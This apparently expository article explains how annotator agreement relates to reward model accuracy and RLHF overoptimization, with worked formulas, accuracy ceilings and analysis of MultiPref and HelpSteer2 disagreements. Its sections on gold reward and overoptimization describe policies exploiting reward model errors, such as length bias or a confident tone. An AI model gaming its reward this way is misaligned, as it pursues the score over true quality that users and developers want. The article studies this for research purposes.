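# How annotator agreement by category predicts reward model accuracy and overoptimization

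## Preference labels, reward models and overoptimization

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to score answers so that the scores predict which answers people would prefer. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, but most people can pick the better of two attempts, so developers train the reward model on a finite set of these choices. It can then score any number of new answers without human involvement. Developers use the scores to improve a language model, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

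People don't always agree on which of two answers is better, and how often they agree depends on the task. They will mostly agree about answers to an arithmetic problem but may well disagree about birthday poems. Disagreement in a category is a less reliable predictor than it seems of lower reward model accuracy there, or of a language model going further astray when developers optimize it against the reward model's scores.

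### From an annotator's choice to a label

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date ever. He is nervous, and the couple will cycle to the beach. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves. Summary B omits all three but mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. An annotator reads the post and both summaries and chooses the better one. If the annotator chooses A, the dataset gains one preference pair, which consists of a prompt (the post), two answers (the summaries) and a label marking A as the winner.

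Annotators could reasonably choose either A or B. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read nothing else. One annotator may choose A because they think the first-ever date is the main point. Another may choose B because it keeps the poster's remark that this is no standard first date, since the two have already spent time together. These annotators have diverging preferences. They want different things from a summary, and neither has made a mistake. A third annotator might choose B after misreading the post, which would be label noise, a label that differs from the judgement it is meant to record. The dataset would record this label in the same way as the second annotator's.

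Developers collect preference labels in different ways, some of which hide disagreement before training starts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them declare a tie or decline to compare. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and a pair that someone could not compare was left out of the database. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Labels can also come from another language model, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*.

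Ouyang and colleagues also sorted their prompts by use. Of these, 45.6% asked for generated text, 11.2% for brainstorming, 8.4% for chat and 4.2% for a summary, and the rest had other uses. Below, "category" means a group of this kind, though other datasets use different categories, such as code, mathematics or safety. Developers normally use one reward model for all categories.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

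The agreement rate between two annotators is the share of answer pairs on which both choose the same answer. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two annotators who tossed coins would agree on about half the pairs, and chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), discuss a case in which 95% of items fall under one label. Two people guessing in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing.

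Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected if each annotator chose at random but kept to their own overall proportions. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Artstein and Poesio work an example with 100 items and two labels, and their counts carry over directly to preference pairs. Suppose Ana picks the left-hand answer on 30 pairs and Ben picks it on 40. Both pick left on 20 pairs and both pick right on 50, so $A_o = 0.70$. By chance they would agree on left with probability 0.3 × 0.4 and on right with probability 0.7 × 0.6, which gives $A_e = 0.54$. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, a good deal less impressive than 70%.

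If the left-right order is random and neither annotator favours a side, $A_e$ is 0.5 and kappa reduces to $2A_o - 1$. On plain two-way labels, kappa therefore mostly restates the agreement rate on another scale and ranks the categories in the same order. The choice of measure matters more when annotators use a graded scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", where weighted kappa is the usual choice. It assigns each disagreement a weight, often the distance between the two ratings or its square, and compares the average weighted disagreement $D_o$ with the value $D_e$ expected by chance: $\kappa_w = 1 - D_o/D_e$. Opposite preferences therefore lower kappa more when both annotators are emphatic than when both lean only slightly. Artstein and Poesio warn that weighted kappa is harder to interpret.

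They also warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, which applies directly to reward models. If every annotator prefers longer summaries regardless of quality, kappa will be high but the labels will still be poor guides to quality.

### From labels to a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. No label fixes what that number should be, since the annotator reported only that A beat B. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, begins its derivation with a hidden positive strength $p$ for each item, such that a judge prefers A to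 B with probability $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. Setting $p = e^{r}$ and dividing through by $p_A$ gives

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A wins, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points likewise gives the odds of a win. Only differences count: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

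Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and developers minimize its average over the dataset. Say the model scores A two points above B. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.13. If it favours B, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pulls the two scores towards each other.

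Suppose many annotators judge the beach summaries and a share $q$ of them prefer A. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B)) = q$, which means that the score difference, called the reward margin, equals $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The best margin is 0.4 points for a 60–40 split and 2.9 for a 95–5 split, and it has no upper limit for a unanimous vote. In principle, then, disagreement need not corrupt a reward model and should just produce small margins where people split. Whether trained models behave that way has to be tested, since most datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair, and the model has to infer the split from similar pairs.

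Low agreement in a category is also ambiguous. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a Bradley-Terry formula that divides the difference in true reward by a noise scale $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes labels less sensitive to quality. Only the ratio of the reward difference to $\beta$ can be estimated from labels, so low agreement could mean that the answers are nearly equally good, or that they differ a lot and the annotators are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues added a different kind of noise, a 10% chance that a person responds at random. Under that assumption, no answer wins more than 95% of the time, however much better it is, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry the better answer's win rate approaches 100% as the quality gap widens. Both models also give each answer a single true score, which describes neither group if half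 the annotators want brevity and half want detail.

The standard test of a finished reward model is its accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scores the labelled winner higher. Guessing gives 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy more strictly, as the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the true reward does. The two definitions agree only if the test labels are right. Where annotators contradict one another, no model can match every label, which limits measured accuracy. Under either definition, scoring the winner 0.01 points higher counts as much as scoring it five points higher. To compare categories, developers need a separate accuracy figure for each kind of task, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that reports accuracy separately for six domains.

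### From reward model to policy

The policy is the language model whose answers developers want to improve. They can use a reward model on it in two main ways.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters untouched. For the beach post, the policy writes, say, 16 summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means harder optimization. The usual yardstick for how hard is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the answers that come out, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the formula for best-of-n:

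$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Four samples give a divergence of 0.64, sixteen give 1.8 and a thousand give 5.9, so each increase in divergence from the starting policy requires many more samples than the last.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in the work of Stiennon and of Ouyang and their colleagues proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximizes is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$:

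$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty term, averaged over the policy's answers, is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. If the new policy makes a summary a hundred times more probable than before, that summary loses $4.6\lambda$ points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its answers close to those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are most reliable. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

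Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size, because the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a two-point lead multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^4$, about 55, while a lead of 0.4 points, the correct margin for a 60–40 split, multiplies them by 2.2. Overconfidence about a contested pair can therefore push the policy strongly toward one response without lowering the reward model's accuracy.

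### Gold reward and overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) start *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model is such a measure, and overoptimization occurs when further optimization still raises its score while true quality stalls or falls.

Locating that point requires measuring true quality repeatedly during optimization, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model. It labels pairs of answers, a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and the researchers optimize the policy against the proxy. The gold model's scores then show whether the policy has actually improved, and by how much. The gap between proxy and gold scores indicates how far the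 policy has exploited the proxy. A related quantity, policy regret, is the gold reward a policy forgoes because developers optimized it against the proxy instead of the gold reward. This setup leaves out individual annotators' lapses and the disagreements between annotators. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as the winner, so disagreement enters such an experiment only if the researchers add it.

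Why should optimization find errors at all? Gao and colleagues give a simple model in which the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected gold reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

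Half of any apparent gain is real when noise and quality have equal variance, and a quarter is real when noise has three times the variance of quality. However hard one optimizes, the gold reward never falls in this model, though it rises less than the predicted reward. For it to fall, the errors must take some other form, such as a bias toward length or a confident tone that the policy can exploit indefinitely.

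A bias that all the annotators share raises agreement, so high agreement doesn't guarantee a reliable reward model. The bias persists however much data they label, and it gives the policy a consistent error to exploit. Careless, scattered labels might only make the reward model less accurate, and more data could average out many of those errors.

### The two links

The argument from annotator agreement to a misbehaving policy has two links, and each can break separately.

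Reward models should order fewer pairs correctly in categories where annotators agree less. This must be true to some extent, because the test labels are as inconsistent as the training labels. It is still an open question whether agreement predicts accuracy beyond this effect. For example, annotators with an answer key may agree almost perfectly about a hard mathematics problem that the reward model cannot solve.

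In categories where a reward model orders fewer pairs correctly, a policy optimized against it should gain less true quality, or start losing it sooner. Razin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Benchmark pairs often come from other models, so accuracy on them may not reflect accuracy on the answers the policy produces during training. They also prove that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

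## How far agreement limits measured accuracy

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected a large preference dataset for Anthropic by having crowd workers chat with a language model and pick one of two replies at each turn. The researchers later judged about 320 of the test pairs themselves, and their choices matched the crowd workers' only about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who labeled the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs, give or take 1.5 points.

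*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites both figures and puts agreement among annotators at about 0.6 to 0.7. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper but presents the agreement rate as a limit on accuracy, giving a ceiling of between 60 and 70% for test sets such as Anthropic's and the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues.

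Published accuracies don't fit that ceiling. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their results on helpfulness data gives 72% for a reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 training comparisons. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, comes out within half a point of that. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% when predicting the preferences of the annotators whose labels they were trained on. Lambert and colleagues' own results include one model that scored 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness test set and another that scored 76.7% on the summarization data.

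Annotator agreement compares two people who are both inconsistent, whereas measured accuracy compares one inconsistent person with a reward model, which need not be inconsistent.

### The range of the ceiling

For a single pair, let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the better-liked answer, so $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The test label comes from one annotator picked at random, so the best a model can do is choose the better-liked answer, which matches the label with probability $p$. The accuracy ceiling of a test set is therefore the average of $p$ over its pairs. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines the ceiling for emotion labels the same way, as the average of the largest label probability.

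Two random annotators agree if both choose the better-liked answer or both choose the other one:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

With a 75–25 split, the ideal model matches the label 75% of the time but two annotators agree only 62.5% of the time.

If $p$ is the same for every pair, solving for $p$ gives the ceiling directly:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 63% then allows an accuracy of 75.5%. But annotators would also agree 63% of the time if they were unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 74%, since they would agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones. The ideal model would get the same proportions right, so the highest possible accuracy in this case is 63%, the same as the agreement rate.

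Every other mixture of pairs falls between these two cases. To see why, let $m = 2p - 1$ be the better-liked answer's lead, which is 0.4 for a 70–30 split. Averaged over the test set, agreement is $(1 + \overline{m^2})/2$ and the ceiling is $(1 + \overline{m})/2$. Since $m$ is never more than 1, its square is never larger than $m$ itself, so the ceiling is at least $a$. And the average of $m$ cannot exceed the square root of the average of $m^2$, so

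$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the ceiling can take. For InstructGPT's 72.6%, the ceiling could be as high as 83.6%. Agreement is least informative about the ceiling at 62.5%, where the gap between agreement and the upper limit is widest, at 12.5 points. Anthropic's agreement rate is almost exactly 62.5%.

These points also apply outside reward models. Inoshita credits simulations by Richie and colleagues with showing that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) notes that in search and ranking, annotators may agree or disagree on the cases that matter most, so results with the same agreement score can differ greatly in reliability.

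A real dataset probably lies between the two ends of the range, because some pairs contain one reply that is plainly off the point and others contain two that hardly differ. Locating the ceiling within the range requires more than three labels per pair. If the agreement rate is $a$, the chance that three random annotators all agree is $(3a-1)/2$ however the splits vary from pair to pair, so a third label adds no information about how they vary. A fourth label helps only a little. With 63% agreement, four annotators would be unanimous on 32.8% of pairs if every pair had the same split, and on 35.3% if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split in the wider population. Separating even these extremes would take well over a thousand pairs.

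Researchers also can't simply average the largest share of annotators who agree on each pair. If three annotators toss coins, all three match a quarter of the time and two out of three match otherwise, so the average largest share is 75%, although no model could beat 50%. Inoshita compared estimators on GoEmotions, a dataset with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated share of unavoidable errors ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the estimator. Researchers should report a similar range when they estimate a ceiling for preference data, and readers should be somewhat suspicious of a single number.

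### Whose agreement?

The derivation assumes that annotators are interchangeable, meaning that the two whose agreement is measured come from the same pool as the one who supplies the test label. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate roughly meets this condition, but Anthropic's 63% does not because it measures agreement between researchers and crowd workers.

Suppose all the crowd workers would agree with each other on every pair, and the researchers, using different standards, would disagree with them on 37% of pairs. Agreement between the groups would be 63%, but a reward model could in principle match the crowd workers' labels every time. The upper limit of 75.5% therefore doesn't hold for this dataset. The lower limit of 63% still holds, because a researcher's choice predicts a crowd worker's choice with 63% accuracy, and the best possible predictor must be at least that accurate.

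A percentage estimated from 320 pairs also has a standard error of nearly three points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, since their reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. The model that reached 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data therefore does not contradict the formula, which gives a limit of 75.5%.

Agreement also varies between groups of annotators working on similar material. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the first group's screening test. Annotators in the second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened annotators did. An agreement rate describes how a particular group judged a particular set of pairs, and it describes the kind of task only loosely.

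### Majority labels

Many test sets take each label from a vote among several annotators. With three voters, the majority picks the better-liked answer with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

When annotators split 75–25 on a pair, the majority vote of three matches the more common preference 84.4% of the time, up from 75% for a single label. If every pair had the split that produces 63% agreement, a vote among three would raise the ceiling from 75.5% to 84.9%. Voting doesn't help on evenly split pairs, because the majority is equally likely to favor either response. If the 63% agreement came from a mix of unanimous and evenly split pairs, the ceiling would stay at 63% no matter how many people voted.

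*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives a small example of an AI judge that matched a group's majority rating more often than the group's members matched one another. Four people and the judge rated 168 images against a rubric. Pairs of people gave the same rating 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the majority rating 67.9% of the time. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, higher than for any pair of humans, but its kappa with each individual was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the human average of 0.53. Much of the judge's apparent advantage came from comparing it with the majority rating, which is steadier than individual ratings.

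Averaging has the same effect on graded scores. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), Uto treats each rater's score as the essay's true score plus a random error, uses the average of two raters as the target, and simulates an ideal scorer that knows every true score. Agreement between the raters understated the accuracy this ideal scorer could reach, especially when the raters were unreliable. At the highest noise level, the ideal scorer reached a weighted kappa of about 0.80 against the averaged scores, while the two raters reached 0.48 with each other. At the lowest noise level, the figures were 0.99 and 0.985.

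Comparing an agreement rate with an accuracy therefore requires knowing how many people determined each test label. If individuals agree 70% of the time, the accuracy ceiling can be as high as 81.6% against single labels and 91.1% against the majority vote of three people.

### One model, three scores

Call a model's true accuracy $A$ the share of pairs on which it scores the better-liked answer higher. The model matches a noisy label in two ways: it can choose the better-liked answer when the label does too, or choose the other answer when the label is also "wrong". If the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', its measured accuracy is

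$$M = A\,p + (1-A)(1-p).$$

A hypothetical reward model has a true accuracy of 85% on arithmetic, on travel advice and on birthday poems. Annotators agree on 90% of the arithmetic pairs, 70% of the travel pairs and 60% of the poem pairs. All numbers in the table are hypothetical, and the scores in the last two columns are calculated with the same $p$ for every pair within a category.

| Category | Agreement | Ceiling, single labels | Highest ceiling, majority of three | Measured accuracy, single labels | Measured accuracy, majority of three |
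|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 90–94.7% | 99.2% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| Travel advice | 70% | 70–81.6% | 91.1% | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| Birthday poems | 60% | 60–72.4% | 81.3% | 65.7% | 71.9% |

When scored against single labels, the model appears almost 16 points less accurate on poems than on arithmetic, although it judges both equally well. Using majority labels reduces the gap to 12.5 points. Agreement and measured accuracy should therefore correlate across categories even if agreement has no effect on what reward models learn.

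Agreement varies enough between real categories to affect measured accuracy. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, human annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. If single annotators supplied the test labels, the imaginary model above would score 72.1% on helpfulness and 79.7% on harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements per pair on 11 kinds of instruction, and human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%. Those annotators could also declare a tie, so the formulas, which assume two possible answers, fit that dataset only roughly.

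Turning the equation round recovers the true accuracy from the measured one:

$$A = \frac{M - (1-p)}{2p - 1}.$$

The correction magnifies sampling error. For the birthday poems, $2p-1$ is about 0.45, so each point of error in the measured accuracy becomes 2.2 points in the corrected one. The correction also depends on how agreement is assumed to vary across pairs. The InstructGPT reward models' 72.4% accuracy is almost identical to the 72.6% agreement rate, but these two percentages alone don't determine how much room the models had to improve. If every pair had the same split, the corrected accuracy would be about 83%, leaving plenty of room. If every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, the models would have ordered more than 99% of the unanimous pairs correctly, leaving almost none.

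Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied a correction of this type to travel plans in *TripScore*. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, and the majority verdict became the label. Individual experts agreed with each other 71.7% of the time. The researchers' automatic scoring formula matched the majority on 60.3% of pairs, and they estimated its noise-adjusted accuracy at about 68.9%, against a human ceiling of 83.9%.

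Those numbers come from a model with three possible verdicts in which a single expert is right 83.9% of the time. But the 60.3% was measured against majority votes, which are more reliable than single experts. By the two-answer formulas above, a majority of three such experts would pick the better-liked itinerary about 92% of the time, and the corrected accuracy would be roughly 62%. Most of the apparent improvement from 60.3% to 68.9% seems to come from correcting the three-expert votes as if a single expert had made each label.

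### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that a model is as likely to err on a clear pair as on a contested one, but reward models probably do better on clear pairs. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on half of the pairs and split 60–40 on the other half, and the model's true accuracy is 85%. If it is 85% accurate on both halves, its measured accuracy is 71%. If it gets every unanimous pair right and 70% of the contested ones, its true accuracy is still 85%, but its measured accuracy is 77%. Two categories with equal average $p$ and equally accurate models can therefore show different measured accuracies, depending on how the mistakes are divided between clear and contested pairs.

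Reward model accuracy also depends on which answers are compared. Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies had high scores. The researchers suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two good replies tend to have similar scores. A category's accuracy ceiling may drop as the language model improves, because the model's answers become closer in quality. An agreement rate from old answers could then overstate how predictable the labels on new ones will be. Bai and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the crowd worker expressed only the weakest preference, so their data may look more consistent than an unfiltered set would.

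"True accuracy" here means only how often the reward model agrees with the majority of annotators. If a 60–40 split reflects different preferences, the minority's labels are not mistakes that a correction could remove.

Measured accuracy fails most seriously when the reward model shares the annotators' biases. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers to reward honest replies but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learns to favour these links is measured as more accurate, because its accuracy is judged against the annotators' choices.

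Suppose that 80% of annotators favour the better-liked answer in every pair, but in a fifth of the pairs that answer is the worse one because its link is fake. A model that always follows popular opinion scores 80%, which the correction raises to 100%, even though the model picks the worse answer a fifth of the time. A model that spots every fake link and picks the better answer in every pair scores only 68%. The agreement rate is 68% whether or not any links are fake, so it can't reveal the problem.

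Bai and colleagues found something similar in a comparison they wrote themselves rather than collected from crowd workers. One reply admits not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher. The researchers point out that humans wrote both replies, while the models had trained only on machine-written text, so the unfamiliar material may partly explain the result.

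Testing a reward model on new annotators can help show whether it has learned preferences specific to the annotators who labeled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the training groups. The 2.8-point drop suggests that little of the accuracy depended on tastes peculiar to the training groups, though this test can't detect a bias that all five groups share.

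That requires test labels with some basis other than the same kind of quick preference. Lambert and colleagues provide a comparison with RewardBench, where people have checked the labels for most of the pairs. The three-billion-parameter model that scored 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored 48.8 overall on RewardBench, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing. ArmoRM, a larger model, scored only 69.7% on the Anthropic data but 89.0 on RewardBench. The smaller model's size and apparently narrow training may account for much of this difference. Still, a developer who compared the two only on the crowd workers' labels would have chosen the wrong model.

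## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: what annotators disagree about

The accuracy ceiling depends on how often annotators disagree, whatever their reasons. Finding those reasons requires each annotator's individual choices, which public preference datasets rarely included. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released these choices for two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and examined the pairs on which annotators disagreed. The researchers conclude that most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, not mistakes. They make a good case that taste plays a part, but their evidence doesn't rule out a good deal of inconsistency.

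### Two datasets and one rule

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. Annotators could rate either answer as significantly or slightly better, or declare a tie. The 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each.

The unfiltered HelpSteer2 dataset has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000. The annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness instead of choosing between the two. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited two extra annotators when the first three gave scores more than two points apart, so contested answers tend to have more scores. They also removed prompts containing code because their annotators lacked the expertise, so the dataset can't show how much annotators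 agree about code.

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was significant. If one person finds A significantly better and another finds B slightly better, the pair diverges. If both preferences are slight, it doesn't. By this rule 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The weighted kappas, with squared distances as weights, are 0.268 and 0.389. (Wang, Dong and colleagues report 0.791 for helpfulness scores in the published HelpSteer2, after discarding about half of all annotations.)

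The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because adding annotators makes it more likely that someone will disagree. If nine people in ten preferred the same answer on every pair, four annotators would still split on 34% of pairs and three annotators on 27%. Some of the gap between the datasets could therefore come from MultiPref's fourth annotator. Agreement is also lower in MultiPref when measured by kappa, which avoids this problem by comparing annotators two at a time.

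Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that annotators made opposite choices on 45.6% of MultiPref pairs, counting even slight preferences. In most of these disagreements, then, at least one annotator had a significant preference.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues built their list of causes by reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

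| Cause | What annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Declining on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
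| Capabilities | Declining because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and an annotator's choice probably depends on whether they prefer a longer or shorter answer.

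An underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes itself as a robust and scalable server. The other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Someone who wanted to practise database commands would prefer the second, but the prompt doesn't mention practice.

The errors look different. In another HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo $n$. One answer recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither method finds a generator on its own, and an annotator who doesn't know number theory could pick either answer.

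The mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to elicit harmful answers, while over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. This probably explains why only MultiPref has disagreements over safety and over which of two refusals is better. A category's agreement rate could therefore change if developers sampled different prompts of the same general kind.

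### Agreement on separate qualities

MultiPref's annotators also judged particular qualities of the answers. Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators made opposite choices on helpfulness for 42.8% of pairs, but were fully consistent on harmlessness for 87.1%. Much of that consistency probably comes from prompts like the necklace question, where neither answer could hurt anyone. It may not be a good guide to prompts that invite harm, where annotators split over refusals.

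HelpSteer2's annotators scored answers on five qualities. In the initial collection, Wang, Dong and colleagues measured weighted kappas of 0.472 for correctness, 0.465 for helpfulness, 0.342 for verbosity, 0.293 for complexity and 0.169 for coherence. Coherence is hardly a matter of taste, and its low kappa is probably due to almost all the answers being coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 in the published dataset. When nearly every answer scores close to the maximum, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements are enough to push kappa down. A low kappa in one category of prompts could likewise come from uniform scores rather than frequent disagreement.

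### How much of the disagreement is error?

Errors account for 14% of the coded MultiPref pairs and 24% of the coded HelpSteer2 pairs, so taste and ambiguity seem to dominate. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many pairs the percentages are based on, but 19 of the 20 percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per dataset. If so, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 26% for MultiPref and from 14% to 37% for HelpSteer2. Even the upper ends are well below half, so the small sample isn't the main weakness of this argument.

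A bigger problem is that the error category covers hallucinations and other mistakes in the answers, but no category covers annotators who misread the prompt, lost concentration or clicked the wrong button. A coder will usually still find an apparent cause for such a split in the answers, because almost any two differ in length or layout. Zhang and colleagues coded only diverging pairs, so their 38% for verbosity has no baseline. Many pairs on which everyone agreed may also differ a lot in length.

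The coders sometimes disagreed about the causes too. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when the whole list of causes had to match. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping lists.

The HelpSteer2 correctness scores suggest that error is more common than the coding implies. In the unfiltered ratings, Wang, He and colleagues found correctness scores at least two points apart for 42.0% of answers, close to the 43.5% for helpfulness. Two people can reasonably differ about whether an answer is helpful, but if they differ by two points about whether it is correct, there is a good chance that one of them has missed something. Some annotators may also have given high correctness scores to answers they simply liked, since correctness and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.94 in the published dataset.

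Asking the same person twice is a more direct test, because someone with stable tastes should make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks their usual answer 80% of the time would repeat a choice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Four such people with identical tastes would split on 59% of pairs, more than the 45.6% in MultiPref.

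This figure comes from a small retest of answers that draw on an assistant's memory of the user, so it does not measure MultiPref. Some of the changed choices may have been moves to "about the same".

People may also have no settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which one person scored identical content at least 15 points apart. It classifies only one case as a genuine but unsettled preference and attributes the rest to people having no real opinion, forming one on the spot, or having trouble with the rating method. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common it is.

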